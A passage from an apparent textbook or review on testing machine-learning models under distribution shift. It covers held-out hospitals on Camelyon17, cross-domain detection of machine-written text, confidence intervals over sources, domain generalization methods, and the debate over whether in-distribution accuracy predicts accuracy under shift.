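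Recht and colleagues tested finished models on new pictures of the same classes, so their result concerns what those models had learned. Salaudeen and Hardt retrained the models on ImageNot and found that the designs that did better when trained on ImageNet also did better when trained on ImageNot. This does not show that a model trained on ImageNet can cope with the pictures in ImageNot, or that the best design for photographs is the best for medical scans. Although the order of the designs agrees across the two datasets, a design's accuracy on one is a poor guide to its accuracy on the other.

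## Holding out a whole hospital or a whole kind of text

The teams that rebuilt CIFAR-10 and ImageNet tried to take their pictures from the same source as the originals. But when a hospital buys a diagnostic program, the program has usually been trained on other hospitals' patients. To estimate how well it will work at a new hospital, researchers keep all of one hospital's data out of training and test on that data. This method, called leave-one-source-out testing, suits any data that come in groups, such as photographs from different cameras or texts of different kinds. Researchers with several sources can hold out each one in turn and average the results.

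### Why a random split is not enough

A random split puts images from every hospital into both the training set and the test set. Suppose that 80% of hospital A's images show a tumour and 20% of hospital B's do. A program that identifies only an image's hospital, and labels every image from A "tumour" and every image from B "healthy", gets 80% right on a random split. At a third hospital, where half the images show tumours, it gets about 50% right, the same as guessing.

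The hospital a tissue image came from can affect how a model represents it. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) examined ten models that turn each tissue image into a list of numbers, with similar lists for images the model treats as similar. In all ten, images from the same medical centre tended to have similar lists. In nine, the medical centre had more influence than the type of cancer on which 200 images had the lists closest to a given image's.

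Leinonen, Wong and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification*, combined 103,438 heart recordings from five sources in China, the United States and Europe, and trained several kinds of model to diagnose heart conditions. Repeated random splits overestimated how well the models would do at a new source, even when the training data came from several sources. Leaving out a whole source at a time gave estimates that had almost no bias but varied more.

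As with MNIST, a score on a random split is sound evidence only about new cases from the same sources.

### Tumour detection at a fifth hospital

Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) worked with experts in the relevant fields to assemble *WILDS*, a collection of ten datasets with distribution shifts that arise in real use. One of them, Camelyon17, contains about 450,000 small images ("patches") cut from 50 microscope slides of lymph nodes, ten slides from each of five Dutch hospitals. The model must decide whether the centre of a patch contains any tumour. At every hospital the answer is yes for half the patches, so recognising the hospital doesn't help by itself.

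The training data come from three hospitals, the validation data from a fourth and the test data from a fifth. Koh and colleagues trained the same network ten times, changing only the random seed, which sets the network's starting values and other chance elements of training.

| Source of the patches | Average accuracy | Standard deviation over ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| The three training hospitals, patches held out | 93.2% | 5.2 points |
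| The fourth hospital (validation) | 84.9% | 3.1 points |
| The fifth hospital (test) | 70.3% | 6.4 points |

The first two figures are probably too favourable. The held-out patches from the training hospitals come from the same 30 slides as the training patches, and neighbouring patches can share pixels. *PRISM* (2026), which also tests models on Camelyon17, treats its same-hospital scores as an upper bound because its training and test patches share slides. The score at the fourth hospital benefits from stopping training when that score was highest.

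Two runs of the same program could easily differ by ten points at the fifth hospital, even though the test has 85,054 patches and the usual interval for sampling error is only about plus or minus 0.3 points. Some runs did well there, but Koh and colleagues found no reliable way to identify them from the training and validation scores, so they ask anyone who submits a result on Camelyon17 to report ten runs.

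Koh and colleagues tested whether accuracy fell from 93% to 70% because the fifth hospital's slides are harder to read, as the new ImageNet pictures turned out to be. They moved one of that hospital's ten slides into the training set and tested on the other nine. Average accuracy on those nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%. The same kind of network can therefore do much better on the same patches after training on a little of that hospital's data, so most of the drop comes from the shift. A similar check gave the opposite result for New York police records of people stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon. Predictions were much less accurate for some racial groups and places than for others, but training models specifically on the worst-served groups did not reduce the differences, so they concluded that distribution shift wasn't the cause.

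Most of the drop in performance at held-out hospitals on Camelyon17 comes from colour. Laboratories stain tissue before photographing it, and the shades differ between laboratories. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) reports the AUC of a different network, which is the chance that it gives a random tumour patch a higher score than a random healthy one (0.5 is guessing). The AUC was about 0.998 at the training hospitals and 0.754 at a held-out one. When the researchers first converted every image to a common set of stain colours, taken from a single training patch, the AUC at the held-out hospital rose to 0.984 and hardly varied between runs any more. A random recolouring of the same mathematical form gave an AUC of 0.631, worse than with no recolouring, so the improvement depended on undoing the actual difference between the laboratories.

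The Camelyon17 result shows that a model can lose more than 20 points when it is tested on data from another hospital in the same country, but it is poor evidence of how much a model typically loses. Koh and colleagues chose the fifth hospital for the test because its patches looked the most distinctive, and they included datasets in WILDS only if the shift caused a large drop. They examined and left out shifts that did little harm, such as some between categories of product review.

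### Detecting machine-written text

Programs that detect machine-written text face the same problem, because nobody can train them on every kind of writing. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, trained RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, to tell human from machine text. On several public benchmarks, it matched or beat the specialised detectors that other researchers had published with those benchmarks.

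They then used MAGE, a benchmark with ten kinds of text and 27 text-generating models. In each round they trained the detector on nine kinds and tested it on the tenth, keeping the generators the same so that only the kind of text changed. They set the detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 1% of human texts. With all ten kinds in training, the detector caught 80.1% of machine texts. On a kind left out of training, it caught 58.8% on average, ranging from 27.4% on news articles to 86.6% on posts from a Reddit debating forum.

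Even the 58.8% depends on data that a real user would not have. Shen and colleagues set the threshold separately for each new kind of text, using 500 labelled human texts of that kind, so the 1% limit on false positives rests on about five texts per kind. With a fixed threshold of 0.95 probability, the detector would have wrongly flagged 60.4% of the 5,000 human texts in the ten rounds as machine-written.

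Next, Shen and colleagues trained a detector on each of four benchmarks and tested it on the others, so both the texts and the programs that wrote them changed between training and testing. IntelLabs contains peer reviews, FAID contains academic writing, and MIRAGE, like MAGE, contains a mix of texts. The table gives the percentage of machine texts caught when the detector wrongly flags 1% of human texts. Random guessing would catch 1%.

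| Trained on | Tested on IntelLabs | MAGE | FAID | MIRAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IntelLabs | 99.9 | 3.4 | 34.0 | 26.2 |
| MAGE | 52.9 | 80.1 | 3.8 | 24.2 |
| FAID | 83.2 | 3.5 | 92.4 | 37.5 |
| MIRAGE | 89.1 | 11.9 | 4.2 | 78.4 |

The results depend heavily on which benchmark the detector was trained on. A detector trained on MIRAGE catches 89.1% of the machine-written peer reviews, but one trained on peer reviews catches only 26.2% of the machine texts in MIRAGE. No single measure of distance between two benchmarks could predict both numbers. A new source can also be easier than the old one. On HC3, an early collection of answers by people and by ChatGPT, the detector trained on MAGE caught 89.6% on average, more than it caught on MAGE.

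Each of these transfer figures comes from one training run, so small differences between them mean little. Variation between runs would explain little of the largest differences, unless it is far greater for detectors than it was for the Camelyon17 networks.

Shen and colleagues recovered part of the loss by adapting a second detector with ten labelled human texts and ten machine texts of the new kind, then combining it with the first. The average rose from 58.8% to 69.0%. As with the extra slide in Camelyon17, this result supports a different claim, which applies to users who can label some examples from the new source before they start.

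### Thousands of images, one hospital

Suppose a team tests a program on 10,000 images from one new hospital and it gets 86% right. The usual formula gives a 95% confidence interval of 85.3% to 86.7%. The team then tests it at four more hospitals, with 10,000 images each, and finds accuracies of 82%, 78%, 84% and 75%. None of these is inside the first interval. The formula was correct, but the interval applied only to new images from the first hospital.

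Pooling all 50,000 images gives 81%, plus or minus 0.3 points. That interval is also too narrow for a claim about hospitals in general, because for that claim the sample size is five. The five accuracies have a standard deviation *s* of about 4.5 points. If the hospitals are a random sample of *k* from a population in which accuracy follows a bell curve, the 95% intervals are

$$\text{average over all hospitals: } \bar{a} \pm t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{k}} \qquad\quad \text{next single hospital: } \bar{a} \pm t\,s\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{k}}$$

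where *ā* is the average of the measured accuracies and *t* is a multiplier that allows for the small sample, 2.78 when *k* is 5. The average over all hospitals is then 81% plus or minus 5.6 points, and the accuracy at the next hospital is 81% plus or minus 13.6. A million images from each hospital would leave both intervals almost unchanged. With only one hospital there is no way to calculate *s* at all, so the data give no indication of how much the next hospital might differ.

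Two held-out hospitals are hardly better than one for predicting a model's score at the next. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) repeats ordinary training on Camelyon17, this time choosing the model without looking at either held-out hospital. The model scored 96.6% on held-out patches from the training hospitals, and 78.7% and 67.3% at the other two. The formula for predicting the score at the next hospital gives a margin of plus or minus 125 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

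The same formulas give a more useful result for the ten rounds on MAGE. The average detection rate is 58.8%, plus or minus about 12 points, and the range for the detection rate on the next kind of text is about 18% to 99%. These figures are still rough, because the ten kinds of text were not a random sample of all kinds of writing and any two of the ten detectors shared most of their training data.

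Testing on more sources makes the estimate more precise, but only for sources like those in the sample. *Evidence Field for Histopathology* (2026), which also tests on held-out Camelyon17 hospitals, notes that these tests stay within one collection. All five hospitals are Dutch, and one project gathered their slides. The wildlife dataset in WILDS is less limited because it has photographs from 323 automatic cameras, but a camera in an unfamiliar habitat could still be outside the range they cover.

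How a model behaves at a new hospital may also depend more on that hospital than on the one where the model was trained. *PRISM* covers all 20 pairings of one Camelyon17 hospital for training with another for testing. How well the models' confidence matched their accuracy depended mostly on the test hospital. This is a reason to test at more hospitals, even if that means using fewer images from each.

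### Choosing a model without seeing the test source

Researchers have invented many training methods meant to make models work on new sources. Ordinary training reduces the average error over all the training examples, ignoring where they came from. CORAL also penalises differences between sources in the averages and correlations of a network's internal features. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is designed to learn features for which the same final classifier works best at every source.

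By 2020 many papers reported that such methods beat ordinary training. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) used a program called DomainBed to compare ordinary training with eight specialised methods, giving each the same networks, image processing and number of tuning attempts. The comparison covered seven image datasets and 45,900 trained networks. Ordinary training averaged 67.0% accuracy on held-out sources, and the best specialised method, CORAL, averaged 67.2%.

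They also showed how much depends on the validation data. Every method has settings to choose, and the usual advice is to choose them on data like the test data, which is just what researchers lack when the test source is new. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three substitutes:

- **Held-out examples from the training sources.** This assumes that the new source resembles the training sources.
- **Each training source in turn.** This assumes that the training sources and the new one are all draws from one population of sources.
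- **Examples from the test source itself.** This "oracle" needs no such assumption, but the source is then no longer unseen. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz reject it as a way to benchmark methods.

The clearest example is a set of coloured handwritten digits in which the link between colour and label changes from one source to the next. When tuned on validation data from the training sources, ordinary training scored 52.0% and IRM 51.8%. When tuned on data from the test source (the oracle), they scored 58.5% and 70.2%. Comparing IRM tuned on the test source with an ordinary model tuned on the training sources would therefore show a gain of 18 points. When both are tuned the same way, IRM leads by about 12 points with the oracle and has no advantage with validation data from the training sources.

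Later work has mostly confirmed the main result. On Camelyon17, Koh and colleagues found that CORAL averaged 59.5% accuracy at the fifth hospital and IRM 64.2%, against 70.3% for ordinary training. The specialised methods clearly helped on only one of the ten WILDS datasets, a collection of online comments where the test groups also appeared in training and the aim was to improve results for the worst-served group. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) states that no such algorithm had yet shown a significant improvement over ordinary training. Converting the stain colours did work on Camelyon17, but that method uses knowledge of what differs between laboratories, while CORAL and IRM are meant to learn this from the data.

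Researchers disagree about the best validation data. In DomainBed, held-out examples from the training sources gave better results than leaving out each training source in turn. Koh and colleagues found that a separate validation source did as well or better. They suggest that the findings may differ because WILDS has many more sources, while DomainBed often has a few very different ones, such as cartoons and photographs. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) notes that validation data from the training sources contains the same spurious correlations as the training data, so a model that relies on them gets a high validation score and may then fail on the test source.

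Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that each method assumes something stays the same across sources, and that nobody can test this assumption in advance. A published leave-one-source-out score is therefore evidence about a training method together with a way of choosing its settings, so someone who chooses the settings differently can't expect the same score.

### Estimating performance before the labels arrive

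Often a user has plenty of data from the new source but no right answers for it. The user can then reweight the old test. If long questions are twice as common in the new source, each long question in the old test counts double. This works if the old and new sources differ only in ways the user can measure.

Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, add an allowance for differences nobody measured, such as who wrote the texts, or aspects of a text that are missing from the computer's numerical summary of it. Their bound has the form

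$$\text{worst-case loss} = \text{adjusted loss} + \rho\, C_Y\, C_D\, \sigma\, \nu$$

The loss measures error, and the adjusted loss is the estimate after reweighting. From the data, Lin and colleagues can calculate σ, which measures how badly the known features predict the model's loss, and ν, which grows with the size of the weights. The other three terms describe the missing information: how much it would add to predictions of the loss (*C_Y*), how much it would add to the weights (*C_D*), and how strongly these two effects are correlated (ρ). These can't be calculated from the data, so the user has to choose them. If the adjusted loss is 0.20 and σν is 0.4, the bound is 0.24 when the product of the three chosen terms is 0.1, and 0.40 when it is 0.5.

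The bound also needs two assumptions. First, for cases that match on everything relevant, measured or not, the expected loss must be the same in both sources. Second, anything that can occur in the new source must have some chance of occurring in the old one. A new hospital whose stain never appears in the training data would break the second assumption, because reweighting the existing examples can't produce any with that stain.

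Lin and colleagues tested the bound on GPT-4.1, using MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, as the old source and altered versions of the problems as the new one. Ordinary reweighting overestimated performance, especially when the alterations changed the logic of a problem. As they raised the assumed strength of the missing information, the bound eventually matched the model's true performance. But they needed the right answers to see where it matched, so the experiment shows that a suitable value exists, not that a user could have picked it beforehand. As a guide to choosing the value, they suggest hiding some known features and measuring the effect, which assumes that the unknown features matter about as much as the hidden ones. If the numerical summary misses how the two sources differ, ν also stays small, and the bound looks reassuring unless the user raises the other terms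 to compensate.

Another approach predicts accuracy from the model's behaviour on the unlabelled data. One simple method uses labelled data from the old source to find the confidence level that the model exceeds as often as it is right. The predicted accuracy is the share of new items above that level. This method assumes that confidence and correctness are related in the same way in the old and new sources, which can be badly wrong. The detector trained on nine kinds of text was almost certain about 99.4% of the texts from the tenth kind, but it was right on only 69% of those.

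ODP-Bench compares ten such methods on 29 shifted datasets, using 1,444 trained models. For each dataset, Yu and colleagues scored how well each method ranked the models, from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for a perfect one. On CIFAR-10 pictures with artificial damage such as noise, nine of the ten methods scored above 0.7. On Camelyon17 only two did, and the scores ran from −0.637 to 0.796. The method with the lowest score there compares the answers of different models and relies on a regular relation between their agreement and their accuracy. It scored 0.991 on the damaged pictures, but a hospital that used it to choose between models on Camelyon17 would have tended to pick the worse ones.

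Even a perfect ranking would not show whether the best model is good enough to use. Different methods also succeed on different datasets, so a user needs a reason to trust a particular method on the new source. The most direct way to get one would be to check the method against correct answers from that source, and a few hundred of those answers would also let the user estimate the model's accuracy there in the ordinary way.

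## Does a better ordinary score predict a better score under shift?

Models ranked in almost the same order on the rebuilt CIFAR-10 and ImageNet tests as on the originals, but on Camelyon17 earlier scores did not predict which training runs would do well at a new hospital. Researchers have disagreed since 2021 about how often in-distribution accuracy predicts accuracy under shift. A reliable link between the two would save a lot of work, because in-distribution accuracy is easy to measure, while a test under shift needs labelled data from somewhere else.

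### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from old methods such as nearest neighbours (which labels an image from the most similar training images) to the latest neural networks. They tested each model on held-out data from its training population and on data from a shifted population. They plotted each model as a point, with in-distribution accuracy on the horizontal axis and out-of-distribution accuracy on the vertical.

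They rescaled both axes with the probit function Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative bell curve. It turns 50% into 0, 84.1% into 1 and 97.7% into 2. A step from 97% to 98% is nearly seven times as long on this scale as a step from 60% to 61%. On these axes, the points fell much closer to a straight line. The last column below gives *R*², the share of the variation in out-of-distribution accuracy that the line accounts for.

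| Training data | Shifted test data | Models | *R*² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, another rebuilt test set | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same ten classes, with pictures from ImageNet | 949 | 0.991 |
| ImageNet | The rebuilt test set | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, scored on the worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras | New cameras, models pretrained on ImageNet | 66 | 0.881 |
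| Wildlife cameras | New cameras, models trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

When Miller and colleagues changed a model's size, settings, training time or amount of training data, its ordinary and shifted scores changed together and stayed on the line.

Older theory gives no reason to expect this. It limits the difference between the two accuracies by a measure of distance between the populations, so it can predict one accuracy from the other only when they are nearly equal. Here they were far apart and still predictable. Miller and colleagues offered a simple mathematical model in which it happens. Two classes form round clouds of points in a space with many dimensions. The shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by α and their spread by γ, and also moves their centres in a random direction. For a classifier that separates the classes with a flat boundary, they proved that

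$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{out}}) \approx \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{in}})$$

If α is 0.7 and γ is 1, a classifier with 84.1% in-distribution accuracy gets 75.8% after the shift, and one with 97.7% gets 91.9%. The random movement hardly matters, because in a space with many dimensions a random direction is almost at right angles to the direction the classifier uses. The proof therefore requires the shift to be independent of what the classifier has learned, and much of the later dispute concerns shifts that don't meet this requirement.

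Miller and colleagues also reported exceptions. On Camelyon17, models with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals scored from about 50% to 95% at the new one. On CIFAR-10 pictures with added random noise, *R*² was only 0.44. It rose to 0.93 when they gave the noise the same covariance as the pictures, so that the noise in neighbouring pixels varied together as the pixels do in real images. The line was also less regular on the wildlife photographs when they split the training and test data differently.

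### Effective robustness, and choosing by a single score

A model's effective robustness is its out-of-distribution accuracy minus the accuracy that the fitted line predicts from its in-distribution accuracy. The CIFAR-10 line given earlier predicts about 85.2% on the new test for a model that scores 93% on the old one. If the model actually scores 88%, its effective robustness is 2.8 points.

A model can improve under shift and still lose effective robustness. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) follows vision models that learn by imitating another model. During training, their out-of-distribution accuracy rose, but by less than the line predicted from the rise in their in-distribution accuracy. Effective robustness also depends on which models a researcher fits the line to. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) applies the same idea to language models by removing the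 part of their results that in-distribution performance explains before it compares two shifted test sets. Otherwise, the comparison would mostly show that better models do better everywhere.

Training on other data can move a model off the line. Networks trained on ImageNet, then fine-tuned (trained further on the task's own data), stayed on the usual line for CIFAR-10 and the satellite images but fell on a different line for the wildlife photographs. ImageNet networks with no CIFAR-10 training lost less accuracy on a rebuilt CIFAR-10 test than the line predicted, which suggests that part of the usual loss comes from fitting the original CIFAR-10 collection.

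If the pattern held for every shift, developers could choose between models by in-distribution accuracy alone. Miller and colleagues mention this possibility, writing that "we can focus on a single metric". That choice would require only that accuracy under shift rises with in-distribution accuracy, but predicting how well the chosen model will do also requires the slope and height of the line. To find those, developers or someone else must test several models on labelled data from the shifted population.

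### Scattered points and falling lines

Wenzel, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues (2022), in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, looked for this linear relationship on far more tasks. They fine-tuned more than 31,000 networks of nine designs and tested them on 172 pairs of training and shifted datasets. On some pairs, accuracy after the shift clearly rose in a line with in-distribution accuracy. On others, networks with almost the same in-distribution accuracy, usually close to 100%, had very different accuracies after the shift. Some shifts were so severe that every network did badly, and on the remaining pairs the results were scattered with no clear line.

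Wenzel and colleagues never saw a trend of out-of-distribution accuracy falling as in-distribution accuracy rose. They therefore advised maximising in-distribution accuracy, which predicted performance under shift better than any other measure they could take from a single dataset. Accuracy on another shifted dataset predicted it even better.

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found that accuracy under shift sometimes falls as ordinary accuracy rises. They took ten networks trained on Camelyon17 from different random seeds, froze all but the last layer, and retrained that layer for one to ten passes through the data, using ten new seeds each time, which gave 1,000 models. For nearly every network, as the number of passes changed, accuracy at the training hospitals and accuracy at the new hospital moved in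 opposite directions. The differences at the training hospitals were small, so Teney and colleagues also trained last layers in sets of 24, with a penalty when layers in a set relied on the same features. These models covered a wider range, and their accuracy at the new hospital first rose with accuracy at the training hospitals and then fell.

They also showed how a study might miss this. When they kept only the models trained for ten passes and plotted all ten networks together, the plot showed a vertical band, like the ones Wenzel and colleagues had seen, instead of falling lines. The networks differed so much from one another at the new hospital that the trend within each was hidden. A study also cannot find a trade-off if it discards models with lower in-distribution accuracy before looking at the shifted scores.

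Teney and colleagues found inverse correlations of varying strength on four of five other datasets, but they say it is hard to estimate how common such correlations are. On Camelyon17, published methods that use extra knowledge of the task beat all of the team's models at both the training hospitals and the new one, so the trade-off there isn't a fixed limit. Still, the team's results show that a developer who stops training when in-distribution accuracy is highest may pass over a version that works better elsewhere.

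Wrong training labels can reverse the relation, so that models with better ordinary scores do worse under shift. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 models on satellite images in which the region of the world was a clue to the type of object. With correct labels, the models that did better on data like the training data also did better under shift. When the researchers corrupted labels with probability 0.5 and trained models to fit every training label, including the wrong ones, the relation became inverse. Among models that did not fit every label, it was still positive but weaker.

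A model can't memorise a wrong label using the real signal, so it uses irrelevant features instead. When those features later change, the model makes mistakes it would otherwise have avoided. More data doesn't necessarily help, because at the same error rate a larger training set contains more wrong labels to memorise. In a simple simulation with noisy labels, adding data raised in-distribution accuracy and lowered out-of-distribution accuracy. The satellite experiment shows that the reversal can happen with real images, but its labels were unusually bad, so it is weak evidence of how often the reversal happens.

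### When a benchmark can expose a spurious correlation

If models often rely on spurious correlations, testing them under shift should reveal it, and training methods designed to avoid such correlations should outperform ordinary training. On most benchmarks neither happens. In DomainBed, for example, the specialised methods did no better than ordinary training. This could mean that spurious correlations are rarely a problem in practice. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue instead that most of the benchmarks contain the wrong kind of shift.

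In an earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo (2024) say that for a shift to be of the right kind, it must either reverse the correlation between the correct answer and the features that don't cause it, or make that correlation weak enough relative to the noise.

An example from Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) helps show what "sufficiently" means. A model learned to recognise collapsed lungs from X-rays, but many patients in its training data already had a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube could miss the patients who most need a diagnosis.

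A simplified version has two clues, the appearance of the lung and the tube. The label *y* is 1 for a collapsed lung and −1 for a healthy one. The lung's appearance gives the number *y* plus standard normal noise. The tube gives *r* times *y* plus independent noise of the same size, with *r* = 1 in the training data. One model uses only the lung's number, another adds the two numbers, and each predicts *y* from the sign of its result. The first model's accuracy is Φ(1), and the second's is Φ((1 + *r*)/√2).

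| Strength of the tube clue, *r* | Model that uses the lung only | Model that uses both |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (as in training) | 84.1% | 92.1% |
| 0.5 | 84.1% | 85.6% |
| 0 (the tube is uninformative) | 84.1% | 76.0% |
| −1 (the clue is reversed) | 84.1% | 50.0% |

The model that uses the tube stays ahead until *r* drops below about 0.41. In a benchmark with *r* at 0.5, the spurious correlation has changed, but that model still ranks first, as it does on the in-distribution test.

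Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal reliance on spurious features, and find that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold. A benchmark that shows the line therefore probably fails them. This isn't certain, because the derivation rests on assumptions about the data and researchers fit the line to whatever models they happen to have. The absence of the line is weaker evidence that a benchmark is a good test of spurious correlations, because random variation between runs can also scatter the points.

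Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues examined the leading benchmarks and found that most showed the line. They call these benchmarks misspecified, meaning unsuited to measuring robustness to spurious correlations. Such a benchmark can still suit another purpose. For someone who wants to install wildlife cameras in new places, photographs from other new cameras are a sensible test whether or not they produce a line. But a benchmark where spurious features still improve predictions is unlikely to show the benefit of a training method that avoids them. To find better benchmarks, the researchers suggest looking for natural events, such as a pandemic, that change how features and answers are correlated.

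### What an average can hide

A benchmark can also contain the right kind of shift in only some of its items. Suppose a shifted test set has two parts, and model 2 has the higher in-distribution accuracy.

| | 80% of the items | The other 20% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 70 | 50 | 66 |
| Model 2 | 85 | 35 | 75 |
| Change | +15 | −15 | +9 |

From model 1 to model 2, the average rises by nine points while accuracy on the smaller part falls by 15. With more models like these, a plot of average scores would show a rising line. If the smaller part made up 60% of the cases in actual use, model 1 would average 58 and model 2 would average 55.

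Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, built a method called OODSelect to find such parts without being told where to look. It works as follows:

1. Train many models on the same sources, and measure their in-distribution accuracy.
2. Record whether each model gets each shifted test item right.
3. Give every item a weight between 0 and 1, then adjust the weights to make the correlation between in-distribution accuracy and accuracy on the weighted items as low as possible, while keeping the number of selected items near a chosen target.
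4. Measure the correlation on other models that played no part in the selection.

They trained between 710 and 4,200 models for each dataset. The table shows the largest subset they found on which the correlation was −0.3 or lower.

| Dataset | Shifted test items | Largest inverse subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from a new hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Online comments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
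| Camelyon17, fifth hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| Objects in photographs from a new collection (VLCS) | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Camelyon17, fourth hospital | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Wildlife at a new camera site (Terra Incognita) | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| Sketches, after training on other styles (PACS) | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

On the full set of chest X-rays the correlation was 0.86. On the 55,000 selected images it was −0.60.

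A search over tens of thousands of items could produce this result by chance. Several good models will happen to get some items wrong that several poor models get right, and a search that collects those items will find a negative correlation whether or not the data contain any pattern. Step 4 is the main safeguard, because coincidences in one group of models shouldn't recur in another. The other models might still closely resemble the first group, so Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues also chose items with some families of network and tested them with different families. The inverse correlation on the X-rays changed in strength but remained. It also held when they compared the models' ranks, which a few unusual models can't distort much.

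They compared the selected subsets with random subsets and with the items that most models got wrong. The random subsets kept the strong positive correlation of the full test set, so taking a smaller sample doesn't cause the reversal. The items that most models got wrong had a correlation near zero, so difficulty alone doesn't cause it either. The share of images with no medical finding was 39% in the subset and 38% overall, so the subset wasn't simply a collection of images of sick people, on which a model that often answers "healthy" would do badly. A group of less common conditions around the lungs was more frequent in the subset (68%) than overall (61%).

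These checks make chance an unlikely explanation, but they don't show that spurious correlations are the cause. Wrong labels in the test set could have a similar effect. If an image of a sick patient is labelled "healthy", a model that classifies it correctly loses a point, and better models will lose more of these points, including models that weren't used to select the items. The comparison with the most misclassified items addresses this only partly, because that group mixes mislabelled images with correctly labelled images that are hard to classify. Most of the datasets also lack a plain description of what the selected items have in common. Such a description would let someone collect new images of the same kind and check whether the inverse correlation appears there too.

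A correlation also shows the direction of a trend but not its size. If better models lost one point on 77% of the X-rays and gained ten on the rest, their average would still go up by about 1.5 points. Many users would accept that trade-off, unless the losses fell on patients with a particular condition. In their preprint, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues wrote that the positive correlation is often an artifact of averaging, but in the abstract of the version published at the NeurIPS conference, they write that it "can be an artifact".

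The subsets are also specific to the models that share a training set. The researchers also tested models trained on large collections of pictures and captions, without further training on these tasks. For those models, the correlations on the selected subsets were positive, from 0.62 to 1.00. The researchers don't regard this as evidence of robustness, because either both kinds of test data were outside what the models had trained on for the task, or the models had already seen both, since many of the datasets are public.

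### Diversity shift and correlation shift

*OoD Bench* (Ye, 2022) distinguishes two kinds of shift, and the difference between them explains much of the disagreement. In diversity shift, the new data have features that the training data lacked, as when a model trained on photographs has to classify sketches. In correlation shift, the training data and the new data share the same features, but the link between those features and the right answer changes. The standard example is Coloured MNIST, the coloured digits from DomainBed, where the colour that goes with one label in training goes with the other label in the test. Diversity shift dominates most of the older datasets.

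Miller and colleagues' claim is well supported when a shift has little to do with the features that make some models more accurate than others. Rebuilt test sets and satellite images from later years are examples. A better model has mostly learned more about what distinguishes an airplane from other objects, and that knowledge still helps after the shift. Their critics are right about correlation shift when it is strong enough. It then affects the features that raised in-distribution accuracy, so the proof's independence assumption fails, and the models that gained the most accuracy from those features lose the most.

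Camelyon17 has a diversity shift, since the new hospital's stain colour never appears in training, yet the linear relationship between in-distribution and shifted accuracy breaks down. The training data doesn't determine how a model should treat an unfamiliar stain, so models that agree at the old hospitals can disagree at the new one. In-distribution accuracy is then a poor guide, even though no correlation between a feature and the label has reversed.

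Teney and colleagues sort the patterns by the size of the shift, with rising lines for small shifts and falling lines for larger ones. The noise experiment suggests that size alone doesn't explain the pattern. Two kinds of noise of similar strength gave *R*² values of 0.44 and 0.93, depending only on how the noise was distributed among the pixels.

The amount of training data also matters. On one version of Coloured MNIST, *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) compares ordinary training with a reference model given grey digits, so that it can't use colour. With 500 training examples, ordinary training scored 69.0% under shift and the grey model 82.0%. With 2,000 examples, the scores were 90.0% and 93.0%. More data nearly removed the harm here, but made it worse in the simulation with noisy labels.

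A developer can therefore choose a model by in-distribution accuracy with some confidence if, among similar models, higher in-distribution accuracy has gone with higher accuracy under the same kind of shift, both on average and on the groups that matter. Where the link between the data's source and the answer may change, varying that link and measuring the effect is safer. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) does this for data from several sources with different proportions of each label. Over five training runs, which are very few for a correlation, accuracy on the worst-served group before the shift did not correlate strongly with its accuracy afterwards. A measure of how the labels were spread across sources in the test data predicted accuracy under shift much better, and the relationship was roughly linear. A developer who fits that line in a stress test can estimate how accuracy will change with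 the mix of labels, provided that this mix is what changes in use.

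## Test items on which two rules disagree

The tests described so far draw their items from some population, whether the training population or a shifted one. Suppose that two rules give different answers on one case in 1,000 in that population. The chance that a random test of 1,000 items contains no such case is

$$(1 - 0.001)^{1000} \approx 0.37$$

If two rules disagree on one case in 1,000, about 37% of random 1,000-item tests will contain no disputed cases and give both rules the same score. A single disputed case changes the score by only 0.1 percentage points, while chance variation in a score near 90% is about one percentage point. Researchers need about 3,000 items for a 95% chance of including at least one disputed case. If the rules agree on every case in the population, a random test of any size will give them the same score.

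The alternative is to build items on which the rules give opposite answers. Twenty such items can be more informative than 100,000 random ones. Psychologists have used this method for decades, partly because they often study learners who can't explain what they have learned.

### Infants and made-up syllables

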